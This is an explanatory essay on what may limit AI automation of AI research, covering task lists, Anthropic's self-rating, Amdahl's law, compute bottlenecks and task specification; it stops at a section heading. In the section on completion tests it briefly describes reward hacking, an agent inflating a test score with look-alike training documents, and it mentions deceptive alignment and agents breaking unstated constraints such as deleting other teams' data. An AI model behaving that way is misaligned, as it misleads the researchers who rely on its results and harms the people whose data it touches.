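# What could stop AI from automating AI research: hard-to-specify tasks and what benchmarks miss

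## What does AI research consist of, and how much of it does AI already do?

AI research and development is the work of making better AI systems. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, do most of this work for the most capable systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training of a model. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

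Until a few years ago, people did all of this work. Now AI systems do some of it. AI research automation means using AI systems to develop better AI systems, from choosing questions to running experiments and drawing conclusions. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. If AI systems could do the whole job, each generation could build the next, and many experts expect AI progress would then become much faster. How close AI is to doing the whole job depends on the parts it does not yet do.

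### One project from start to finish

Suppose researchers at such a company notice a fault in their newest language model. When they give it a 300-page contract, it answers questions about the beginning and end correctly but gets questions about the middle wrong.

Somebody first has to decide that this fault deserves attention before a dozen others, and then turn the complaint into a question that an experiment could answer. The training data may have held too few long documents, the model's design may be the cause, or the model may be fine and the company's way of testing long documents may be at fault. The team guesses that the data is the cause.

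Next, the researchers design the experiment. They plan to train four small models that differ only in the share of long documents in their training data, and to ask each model the same questions. They choose small models because training four full-size ones would cost far too much. Choosing the size already takes judgment, since a result from a model that is too small may not carry over to a large one.

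Then someone writes the code that sorts the documents, trains the models and scores their answers. The models train on specialised chips that other teams in the company also want, so the researchers either wait or shrink the project to fit the chips they can get. During training, someone watches for broken machines and signs that a model has stopped learning.

The results are mixed. The model that saw the most long documents does better on contracts and slightly worse on short questions. The researchers have to judge whether the gain is real or due to chance, whether some of the test contracts were in the training data, and whether the effect would hold in a model a thousand times larger. They then decide whether to use the new data mix in the next big training run, run another experiment, or drop the idea. Often they start again with a better question.

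### What an agent can take over

A researcher today would hand several of these steps to an agent, which is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor and a computer. An agent on this project might write the sorting code, start a run, read the error message if the run fails, correct the code and try again. A language model by itself only produces text. The software that turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold. About 30,000 agents were active at the same time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform alone, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the company's figures.

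How far a researcher can rely on an agent depends a good deal on how anyone can tell whether the job was done. Making training code run faster without changing what it computes is a verifiable task, meaning that a program or fixed procedure can score the result quickly and reliably. A timer measures the speed, and a set of checks confirms the output. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a task of this kind. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic points out that these multiples depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Real training did not become 52 times faster, but the differences between the models, and between the models and the person, are still striking.

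Finding out why the model overlooks the middle of a contract, and what is worth doing about it, is an open-ended task. It has no agreed score, and the worker must also decide what counts as progress. A worker could improve the model's answers about contracts but make it worse overall, or explain the fault well without fixing it, and people would disagree about whether either was a success.

Anthropic says its employees take on less clearly specified work as they gain experience. Beginners carry out a task that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. Later they receive only a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and work out the method themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. According to Anthropic, Claude now handles the second kind of work well, so people need to give it a goal but not a method.

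In one of its examples, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting after another, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. Anthropic counts this among its "open-ended" tasks. Claude succeeded at 76% of these in May 2026, up from about 26% half a year earlier, as judged by another Claude model. The label is loose, because although nobody could have written out the steps in advance, everybody knew that success meant the jobs would stop crashing, and the contract project has no such clear sign of success.

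The distinction matters for interpreting benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The well-known benchmark SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, and counts the task as solved if the corrected code passes the project's own tests. Models' scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. This kind of scoring requires somebody to have already found a bug worth fixing and written tests to check the fix.

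### A list of everything researchers do

Estimating what share of AI research AI now does requires a list of the tasks involved. Economists who study automation usually take their lists from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations in the United States and the tasks in each. O\*NET is of little use for AI research. Its closest occupation, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", has fifteen tasks, and the first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That would cover every stage of the contract project, so an entry this broad couldn't show whether an agent had taken over all the coding but none of the judgment.

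In June 2026, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published a finer list, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They complained that forecasters tend to extend trend lines that are easy to measure, such as computing power or benchmark scores, because no one has a direct measure of how much of the research AI can do. A full list of tasks would at least show which parts of the job a rising score covers.

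The list has over sixty tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle much as the contract project did. The fourth category, "Run", starts from finished code and infrastructure and ends with results. Its tasks are grouped under three headings: monitoring runs in progress, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service that answers users' requests stable. The authors split a task whenever they thought AI would take over its parts at very different times. They made especially fine splits in tasks that call for "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a promising training method, because people disagree most about those tasks.

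They then rated how much current AI automates each task. The table shows the scale, with the coding and running of the contract experiment as an invented example.

| Rating | AI's part in the task | In the contract experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI adds nothing | The researcher writes and runs everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasional convenience; the work itself does not change | The researcher looks up a command |
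| 2, assists | Real speed-ups on parts; a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI drafts some functions |
| 3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | AI writes the sorting code, then the training code, each on instruction |
| 4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The researcher asks for the four-way comparison and checks the outcome |
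| 5, autonomous | AI works end to end with little or no human involvement | The comparison gets done and the researcher hardly takes part |

Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective and that the list is a first attempt, based on earlier literature and brainstorming. It also raises a deeper problem: the list describes how people do research. AI systems might never need to write a memo for colleagues, for example, and they might make progress in ways that don't resemble any human workflow, in which case a list like this one would not cover what they were doing.

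### Anthropic's measurement

Three months later, Anthropic applied the scale to itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes figures that any leading AI company could publish and gives Anthropic's own. The stated purpose is to narrow the gap between "what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). Anthropic intends to publish the measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

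*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of its July 2026 work records, internal chat messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 broad and narrow categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating.

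In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher, and none of it was autonomous.

"Leads" is easy to misread because Epoch's definition of a 4 requires less than the word suggests. Wheatley describes the worry about AI shifting from collaborating to leading as a worry about AI making the more consequential decisions, such as where research should go. Under Epoch's definition, a person still makes the request, corrects the course and approves the output. An agent that ran the whole contract comparison on request would therefore count as leading, even though it had no part in deciding whether contracts were worth comparing.

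The figure also depends on where the rater draws the line between a 3 and a 4. If 26% of the work is rated 4, none is rated 5 and over 90% is rated 3 or above, then between 64% and 74% is rated exactly 3. The difference between a 3 and a 4 is mostly how closely a person directed the work, which written records may show poorly. For example, a researcher who changes an agent's course after a conversation in the corridor leaves little trace of it. A slightly different standard could therefore move a lot of the work from 3 to 4, or much of the 26% from 4 to 3.

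The rater was a Claude model that relied on another Claude's findings. The figure could still be right, and a person could not easily have read through 15,000 tasks. But the two models may well share blind spots, which makes the rater a weak check on the other model, and Anthropic built both models and did the work they rated. According to Park, before outsiders could rely on the figure, all companies would need to use a common method, and a third party or another company's model would need to check the judging model. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Until they report, 26% is best treated as Anthropic's rough estimate of itself.

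If the same procedure produced both numbers, the rise since February deserves more weight than the level, because a constant bias in the rater would affect both numbers in the same way. But a count of tasks above a threshold can jump when many of them were just below it. The rise is therefore evidence that a lot of work moved from close direction to supervision within half a year, but weaker evidence of how much more capable the agents became. The absence of any tasks at the top of the scale is probably the most reliable result, since a rater biased in Claude's favor would be expected to rate at least some work as autonomous.

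### The part that people still do

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company aims to have a fuller "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

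The agents' performance varies even within well-defined work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They failed 75% of the time on complex coding for inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. Any single percentage for "AI research" averages over differences of that size, and not all of them are between engineering tasks and tasks that need judgment.

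Researchers have nonetheless long expected automation to get harder at that line. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Two years later, Anthropic says the remaining human advantage is research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. The work already handed to AI seems to have sped up progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

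The qualifier "well-defined" limits that estimate. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six of the latest models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Why do people still do the remaining work, and can anyone tell from benchmark scores whether AI will soon do it too?

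## Which parts of the work could hold back the rest?

Suppose the contract project takes a team ten weeks. The researchers spend eight of those weeks writing, running and correcting code, and the other two choosing the question, planning the comparison and deciding what the results mean. If agents do the code work ten times faster, it takes less than a week. The other two weeks remain, so the whole project goes only 3.6 times faster.

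Those two weeks have become a bottleneck, which is a part of the work that limits the speed of the whole however fast the other parts become. Computer scientists calculate the effect with Amdahl's law. If a share p of the original time goes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the contract project, p is 0.8. Agents that are 10 times faster speed up the whole project by a factor of 3.6, and agents that are 100 times faster speed it up by 4.8. The speedup can't exceed 5, because the project would take two weeks even if the agents' part took no time. With agents that are 100 times faster, the people's part takes up 96% of the project. Making the agents another ten times faster would then save about half a day, while halving the people's part would save a week.

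If AI automates work that took up a share p of the original time, research can speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p). This limit rises steeply as the remaining share shrinks. It is 5 if people's work takes up 20% of the original time, and 20 if it takes up 5%. Anthropic puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of its work. If that were also its share of the original time, and everything else became instant, research could go at least 11 times faster with people still setting every direction.

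The formula also works backwards. If a project of the same kind now takes half as long, AI must have removed at least half of the original time, either by halving every step or by nearly eliminating some steps and leaving others alone. A team that reports a twofold speedup of whole projects but says AI helps with only 30% of the work has made a mistake, because even eliminating that 30% of the time would make projects only about 1.4 times faster.

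### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, but people change how they work when a step becomes much faster. The team spent part of its two weeks deciding which possible cause of the fault to test first. With agents to write the code, it could skip some of that discussion and test three causes at once. This would shorten the part of the work that seemed fixed, though the project would need more chips.

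People also do more of a task when it takes less effort. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so the estimate overstates how much work Claude saved. Asking people how much AI has increased the value of their work avoids some of this problem. Respondents in a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had doubled that value by March 2026, although METR gives reasons to suspect that such answers are too high.

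Extra output can also create more work. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as agents wrote more code, and that its employees now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

A fast start may not last, either. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a case in which training a system needs two processes and AI can improve only one of them. If each process uses half of the computing power, even a perfect improvement to one cuts the total computing power needed by no more than half. Progress speeds up while AI can still improve the first process, then stalls unless AI starts to help with the second. They call this pattern a growth spurt. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses chips at 50% efficiency can become only twice as efficient. So an acceleration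 in AI progress today would not show that the bottlenecks are gone.

### The candidates

Researchers and economists have proposed at least eight bottlenecks. The table shows how each could slow the contract project after agents had taken over the coding.

| Candidate | How it would limit the whole | In the contract project |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying tasks | Agents wait for instructions, or quickly do something nobody wanted | Someone must explain how much harm to short answers is acceptable |
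| Choosing problems | Agents finish work that matters little | The team repairs contract-reading while a worse fault goes unnoticed |
| Telling good ideas from bad | Ideas arrive faster than anyone can sort them | Agents propose 500 causes and nobody knows which to test |
| Reliability over long projects | Errors build up until someone has to check or repeat the work | A sorting mistake in the first week spoils every later comparison |
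| Coordination | Extra agents repeat or undo one another's work | Fifty agents test nearly the same data mix |
| Human review | Finished work waits for a person to read it | The new data mix misses the next training run because nobody has approved it |
| Computing power for experiments | Finished designs wait for chips | The four small models cannot start training |
| Data | Agents have too little to learn from or test on | Too few long contracts come with trustworthy answers |

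Difficulty specifying and checking a task contributes to several of the other difficulties. Someone who cannot say what would count as success will also find it hard to review the result or to let an agent work alone for a month.

Reliability matters more as projects get longer. If a project has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without an error only 37% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and nobody corrects them. To reach 90%, the agent would have to get each step right 99.9% of the time. Agents do catch many of their own mistakes, so the real figures are better, but undetected errors are especially harmful in research. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a researcher described asking an agent to test a method from a paper and hearing that it failed. The method may have failed, or the agent may have made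 a mistake, and if the researcher has to repeat the experiment to find out, the agent has saved very little time.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that coordination could limit research even after AI has automated all of it. A second team that discovers the same algorithm doesn't add to progress the way a second factory making the same car adds to output. More agents speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of changes and tests. Similarly, extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but it still has to wait for each result when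 the next experiment depends on it.

Agents may be much easier to coordinate than people. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment records without years of training. But they also have the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Data would limit research on some kinds of AI more than others. Agents can generate programming exercises and check the answers themselves, but to produce data, a robot has to handle real objects, which takes time however fast the agents run.

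### Computing power for experiments

Even an AI that could do everything a researcher does would need chips to test its ideas. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024 the interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times faster, giving the company 900 times as much mental labour. The company's computing power for experiments would keep growing at the usual rate, and it would have enough additional chips to run the copies.

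Most of the five thought the time and chips needed for experiments would be the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips. The five estimated that overall AI progress would be perhaps 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed their uncertainty. The most cautious expected ten years of progress to take four or five years, while the most optimistic expected sixty years of progress in three. Under Amdahl's law, a 2- to 20-fold speedup means that 5% to 50% of the original time would remain after a 900-fold increase in labour.

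Much of the researchers' disagreement was about how much computing power better thinking could save, for example by removing subtle bugs, stopping hopeless runs early and testing ideas on smaller models. One thought that eliminating all bugs would speed up experiments by 5%, while two others put the speedup at two to five times. Small experiments take mostly programming time, so abundant labour would make them much easier to run. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works on GPT-3 but might not improve the much smaller GPT-2.

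Economists describe this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research computing power K and labour L into a single quantity of research effort:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets how much computing power counts relative to labour. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with labour as the part that speeds up and 1 − γ in place of p.

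Whether chips will hold back automated research depends heavily on σ. Suppose labour and computing power have equal weight, and labour grows 900-fold while computing power stays fixed. With σ close to 0, research effort hardly changes. With σ at 0.5 it doubles, at 1 it grows 30-fold, and at 2 it grows about 240-fold. These figures are for research effort, and progress may grow less if ideas become harder to find.

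Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If the companies responded by using far more of it per employee, that would suggest that one can replace the other. The data supported this, with an estimated σ of 2.58.

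But the largest models were also growing, so experiments close to their size became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of these experiments a company could afford, instead of its raw computing power, they estimated σ at about zero. On that estimate, adding researchers without adding large experiments would achieve nothing. The same 27 yearly observations support opposite conclusions, and which one is right depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models.

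Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one third of the amount used for training. Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. The two figures may count different things. A different constant ratio would not change the results, but a ratio that shifted over the years could. Cunningham and colleagues treat the question as unsettled.

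*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical company with as many chips as today's leaders but far fewer researchers, who also have much less time. It argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many more and much faster researchers to make much more. The argument counts against the view that only chips matter, but a company could lose a lot from having far fewer researchers and still gain little from having far more. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, cutting labour to a thirtieth reduces research effort about 15-fold, while multiplying labour by thirty almost doubles it.

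Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is more optimistic. It argues that thinking can probably replace computing power more easily in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields suggest, and that a shortage of chips may well not slow a rapid acceleration until its late stages.

The supply of chips is also growing quickly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. More chips relieve the bottleneck only if the computing needed for experiments grows more slowly than the supply. Agents also take up chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026),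 an economic model of automated research, includes the chips that run AI researchers but not those needed for experiments. A forecast based only on that model would omit the constraint that the interviewed researchers worried about most.

### What researchers expect to be hardest

All eight researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected automated engineering to drive the automation of AI research over the following five years. Their reasoning fits Amdahl's law, because coming up with hypotheses was essential but seemed to take little time, while coding and debugging took a lot. Two expected agents to write and run experiments from plain-language descriptions within those five years, which might automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only modest help, and one of the eight called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic limit.

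Owen also showed them sample tasks, such as changing part of a model's design as instructed and measuring the result. Six of the eight doubted that AI would manage such tasks in the near future. Agents now do this kind of work at the leading companies, so the optimists were closer to the truth about engineering. But two of the researchers had objected to the test because their own work depended on harder and more open-ended tasks, and progress in engineering does not resolve that objection.

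In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen researchers distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI.

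These counts are not a ranking, because the interviewers did not ask everyone to compare the same list, and a person who separates ideas from execution may not have called ideas the main bottleneck. The sample was also not random, since 25 of the 182 people invited accepted. The interviews still show that researchers who disagree about the future often expect difficulty in the same parts of the work.

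Two of the 25 argued that AI can already generate many ideas, and that the challenge is telling the good ones from the bad. One PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise those few, and models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional.

Suppose one idea in a hundred works and each test occupies a group of chips for a day. A success then takes 100 days of testing on average, and having a thousand more ideas of the same quality would not change that. A researcher or a model that could discard half of the bad ideas without testing them would cut the time to about 50 days. Better judgement about which ideas to test can therefore substitute for more chips, so what looks like a shortage of chips can partly be poor judgement. Some of the 11 interviews that cited computing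 power may reflect both problems.

A scientist at one of the AI companies expected human time, which he called a "massive binding constraint", to stop limiting the work once models could evaluate their own answers. Anthropic instead argues that AI research may not need much inspired judgement. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents are good at. This argument is plausible for engineering faults, which tend to be easy to notice, but it applies less well to the contract project, where people first had to notice the fault and decide that it mattered.

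Most researchers at the leading companies told Field and colleagues that they saw a clear path to automating AI research. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. Company researchers see new systems earlier and have seen past doubts proved wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies want to impress investors, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from better information.

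### Why the experts still disagree

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often talked past one another because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed.

In one scenario, AI takes over more and more of the work, and the faster progress soon removes the remaining bottlenecks. Productivity might rise by 20% at first and later become ten, a hundred or a thousand times higher. In a more modest scenario, automation grows in the same way, but each round of research yields too little improvement to sustain the acceleration. Others expected Amdahl's law to hold, so that the work left to people would limit the overall speedup. AI would write code and run experiments, but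 people would still devise research programmes and operate data centres. In the last scenario, called an "expanding pie", AI takes over some tasks, but researchers keep discovering that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

Most of the disagreement is about what happens to p, the share of the work that AI can speed up. If p rises from 80% to 98%, the maximum research speedup rises from 5x to 50x. If new tasks that need humans keep appearing, p may stay below 100% even if AI takes over every current task, though research could still become very fast.

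Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will easily settle the matter, because each side can explain away results that seem to favour the other. At the time of the workshop, for example, leading models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a sign that the models lacked general intelligence. People who expected fast progress could answer that the models needed better software tools and would soon catch up.

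As AI takes over more research tasks, some people expect this automation to speed up the next round. Others can answer that the automated tasks were unusually easy to define, describe and assess, so rapid progress on them only brings researchers sooner to tasks that aren't. If so, a rising share of automated tasks is weak evidence about the rest, and forecasters need to know what makes the remaining tasks different.

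## Why are research tasks hard to specify?

AI systems have solved problems that defeated people for decades, so difficulty alone can't explain why some research tasks remain with people. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. A wave that starts out spread around a sphere can travel inwards and become very high for a moment near the centre. The conjecture limits how large waves can be on average over a period of time. Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*, writes it as a single inequality:

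‖e^(−it√−Δ) f‖ in L^p(ℝⁿ × [1, 2]) ≤ C · ‖f‖ in W^(s,p)(ℝⁿ), where s = max{0, (n − 1)/2 − n/p} + ε

Here f is the starting wave, and the expression in front of it carries the wave forward to time t. The left side measures the wave's size over all of space between times 1 and 2. The right side measures the starting wave's size, giving more weight to fine ripples as s grows. For each dimension n ≥ 2, finite p ≥ 2 and ε > 0, a single constant C must work for every smooth starting wave that dies away quickly at a distance.

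*王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026), a Chinese news report by 爱范儿, says that the model wrote its proof on 18 October and the next day finished a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Any valid proof would have solved the problem. This one uses quaternionic Monge–Ampère equations, which nobody needed to know about to state the problem. Wang introduces them from the beginning because specialists in the field may never have used them.

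Suppose instead that the team in the contract project asks an agent to "find out whether this training method is worth scaling up", meaning the team's new mix of long and short documents. This request is also one line long, but it leaves "worth scaling up" undefined. The method may be worth scaling up for a product that reads contracts but not for one that answers short questions. Two competent researchers could therefore work carefully and reach opposite answers.

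Even in mathematics, where Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, a person still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a large OpenAI release from October 2026, many of the formal versions differed from the written ones in subtle or significant ways. It also describes most of the written versions as impenetrable, and argues that a proof is valuable largely because it helps people do more mathematics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them. A formal statement specifies what to prove, but nobody has a comparably precise way to specify what would help mathematicians understand why it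 is true.

### Hard to do, hard to specify, hard to check

A task can be hard in three ways, and they don't always go together.

| Task | Doing it | Specifying it | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the local smoothing conjecture | Open for 35 years | One inequality | A computer checks the proof |
| Reply to an email about a job | Takes minutes | Depends on what the recipient wants and has planned | The recipient sees at once whether the reply is right |
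| Predict how a model a thousand times larger will score on a fixed test | Hard | One sentence | Someone has to train the large model |
| Find out whether a training method is worth scaling up | Hard | Hard | Hard, and people may disagree even after the large training run |

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) lists five properties that affect how soon AI automates a research task. Specification and checking are separate properties on the list, and the other three are how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists for that kind of work, and how many fields the worker has to combine. Africa notes that the five tend to occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. If an agent's answer about the training method seems poor, the model may be too weak, the request may have left out something important, or the answer may be good and the team's test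 misleading. A stronger model is the obvious remedy only for the first problem.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also treats how hard a task is to check as a separate property. Someone who requests a mathematical proof can have it checked automatically and needn't trust the worker, but open-ended research requires either a trusted worker or a lot of human oversight. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to June 2026, found that AI does best on structured tasks with an external check and produces plausible results faster than anyone can verify them.

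### The parts of a specification

A task specification is everything a worker must be told or infer to do the task as wanted, including the goal, context, constraints, resources and test of completion. For the conjecture, the inequality is the goal, published mathematics provides most of the context, and Lean provides the test. In research on AI systems, each of these parts is hard to specify.

The goal of a research task changes as results come in. The team didn't need to decide how much harm to short answers was acceptable until the contract experiment gave mixed results. After seeing those results, the team may care more about a new question, such as whether adding the long documents late in training avoids the harm. An agent that sticks to the original request would then be answering a question the team no longer cares about.

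People who delegate work often don't know exactly what they want until they see a result that's wrong. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (Petridis, Liu et al., 2026) cites earlier research on crowdsourcing, where requesters give jobs to many workers online. The requesters often started with a vague idea of what they needed and improved their instructions after seeing incorrect work. Someone chatting with an AI model can do the same within seconds. But if the result takes hours or days to arrive, the requester has to foresee misunderstandings or lose time to them.

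In some research, most of the work is making the goal precise. Africa gives the example of "deceptive alignment", the worry that a model might behave well only while this serves some other aim. To test for it, researchers need a definition precise enough to turn into an experiment, and confidence that the experiment measures what worried them. Three of five research programmes that Africa describes had not found the right precise questions. A model can suggest twenty definitions, but Africa thinks a person still has to judge which one captures the concern, and in March 2026 expected this to remain true for at least 18 months. This is an informed opinion, and Africa calls the quantitative evidence "thin" and asks readers for good benchmarks of the skill.

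**Context** is often missing because nobody wrote it down. Epoch AI's *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025) illustrates this with email. The best models then succeeded about half the time on software tasks that took a skilled person about an hour. Most emails take less than an hour and models wrote fluently, yet people still wrote their own. The post reviews its author's emails from the previous year to identify what had stopped AI from handling them.

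Better writing would not have helped the AI with three of the tasks, because it lacked the necessary information. To answer a message about a possible job, it needed to know whether the author was interested and when they were free to talk. To follow up on a conversation about a project, it needed to know what the two people had said. To advise someone who wanted to do similar research, it needed to know what working at Epoch AI was like. When asked for feedback on a piece of work, the AI instead lacked expertise in the subject.

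Giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but recording conversations at work for it to look up would require new equipment and raise privacy and security problems, and many colleagues would object. Models more capable than those of 2025 still can't know what two people agreed over lunch unless someone tells them.

Research depends on this kind of knowledge too. The contract team may know that a similar data mix failed last spring because of a faulty chip, that a standard test gives unreliable scores, or that another team is about to change how the model reads text. Researchers seldom write up failed experiments as carefully as successes, so an agent that reads the company's documents may repeat an old mistake or avoid a good idea that failed for an unrelated reason. Africa reports that Anthropic named insufficient context and insufficient tools as its remaining obstacles to automation.

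Colleagues fill many of these gaps without noticing. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, says that delegation among people relies on shared context, professional norms and the worker's ability to recognise ambiguity. Its claim that an AI agent cannot recognise when a task leaves out something important is too strong as a general rule, since agents sometimes ask for clarification, but many users seem to expect agents to miss such omissions.

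Petridis and colleagues asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write instructions for a long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. For the colleague they mostly described the purpose and left the method open. For the AI they wrote detailed steps and rules. One participant gave the AI the human version plus orders to report at least once a day, never make assumptions and ask whenever it was uncertain. The participants never ran their instructions, so the study shows what they believed about AI but not whether the extra detail was necessary.

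**Constraints** are hard to list because people often notice one only after somebody breaks it. The contract team would not want an agent to train on its test contracts, use customers' private documents or delete another team's data to make room. A human researcher would know most of this already. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents with incomplete instructions, found that unclear constraints make agents comply less well. It advises users to state which data an agent may open and which changes need approval, and to separate permission to read a report from permission to open the records behind it. This helps with limits the user can think of beforehand.

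**Resources** include chips, money and time, and the right amount depends on what the work finds. A promising result from a small experiment may justify one that costs fifty times as much, while a poor result may justify stopping. The value of another test also depends on what else the company could run on the same chips. If the contract team gave the agent a fixed budget, the agent might stop just before a useful result or spend the whole budget on a hopeless idea.

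**The test of completion** is usually a stand-in for the real aim. The contract team wants a model that reads long documents reliably, but it can only measure a score on, say, 200 questions about 40 contracts. An agent could raise that score by adding practice documents that closely resemble the 40 contracts, and the model might still fail on a customer's contract. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The team can forbid this trick, but it would also have to anticipate others.

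Even a better test would not determine when the agent should stop. A proof is finished when it has no gaps, but evidence about a training method keeps accumulating, and someone has to decide how much is enough to justify the cost of a large training run. The only direct way to test the method at that scale is to do the run, which is the expense the team wanted to avoid.

### When delegating saves time

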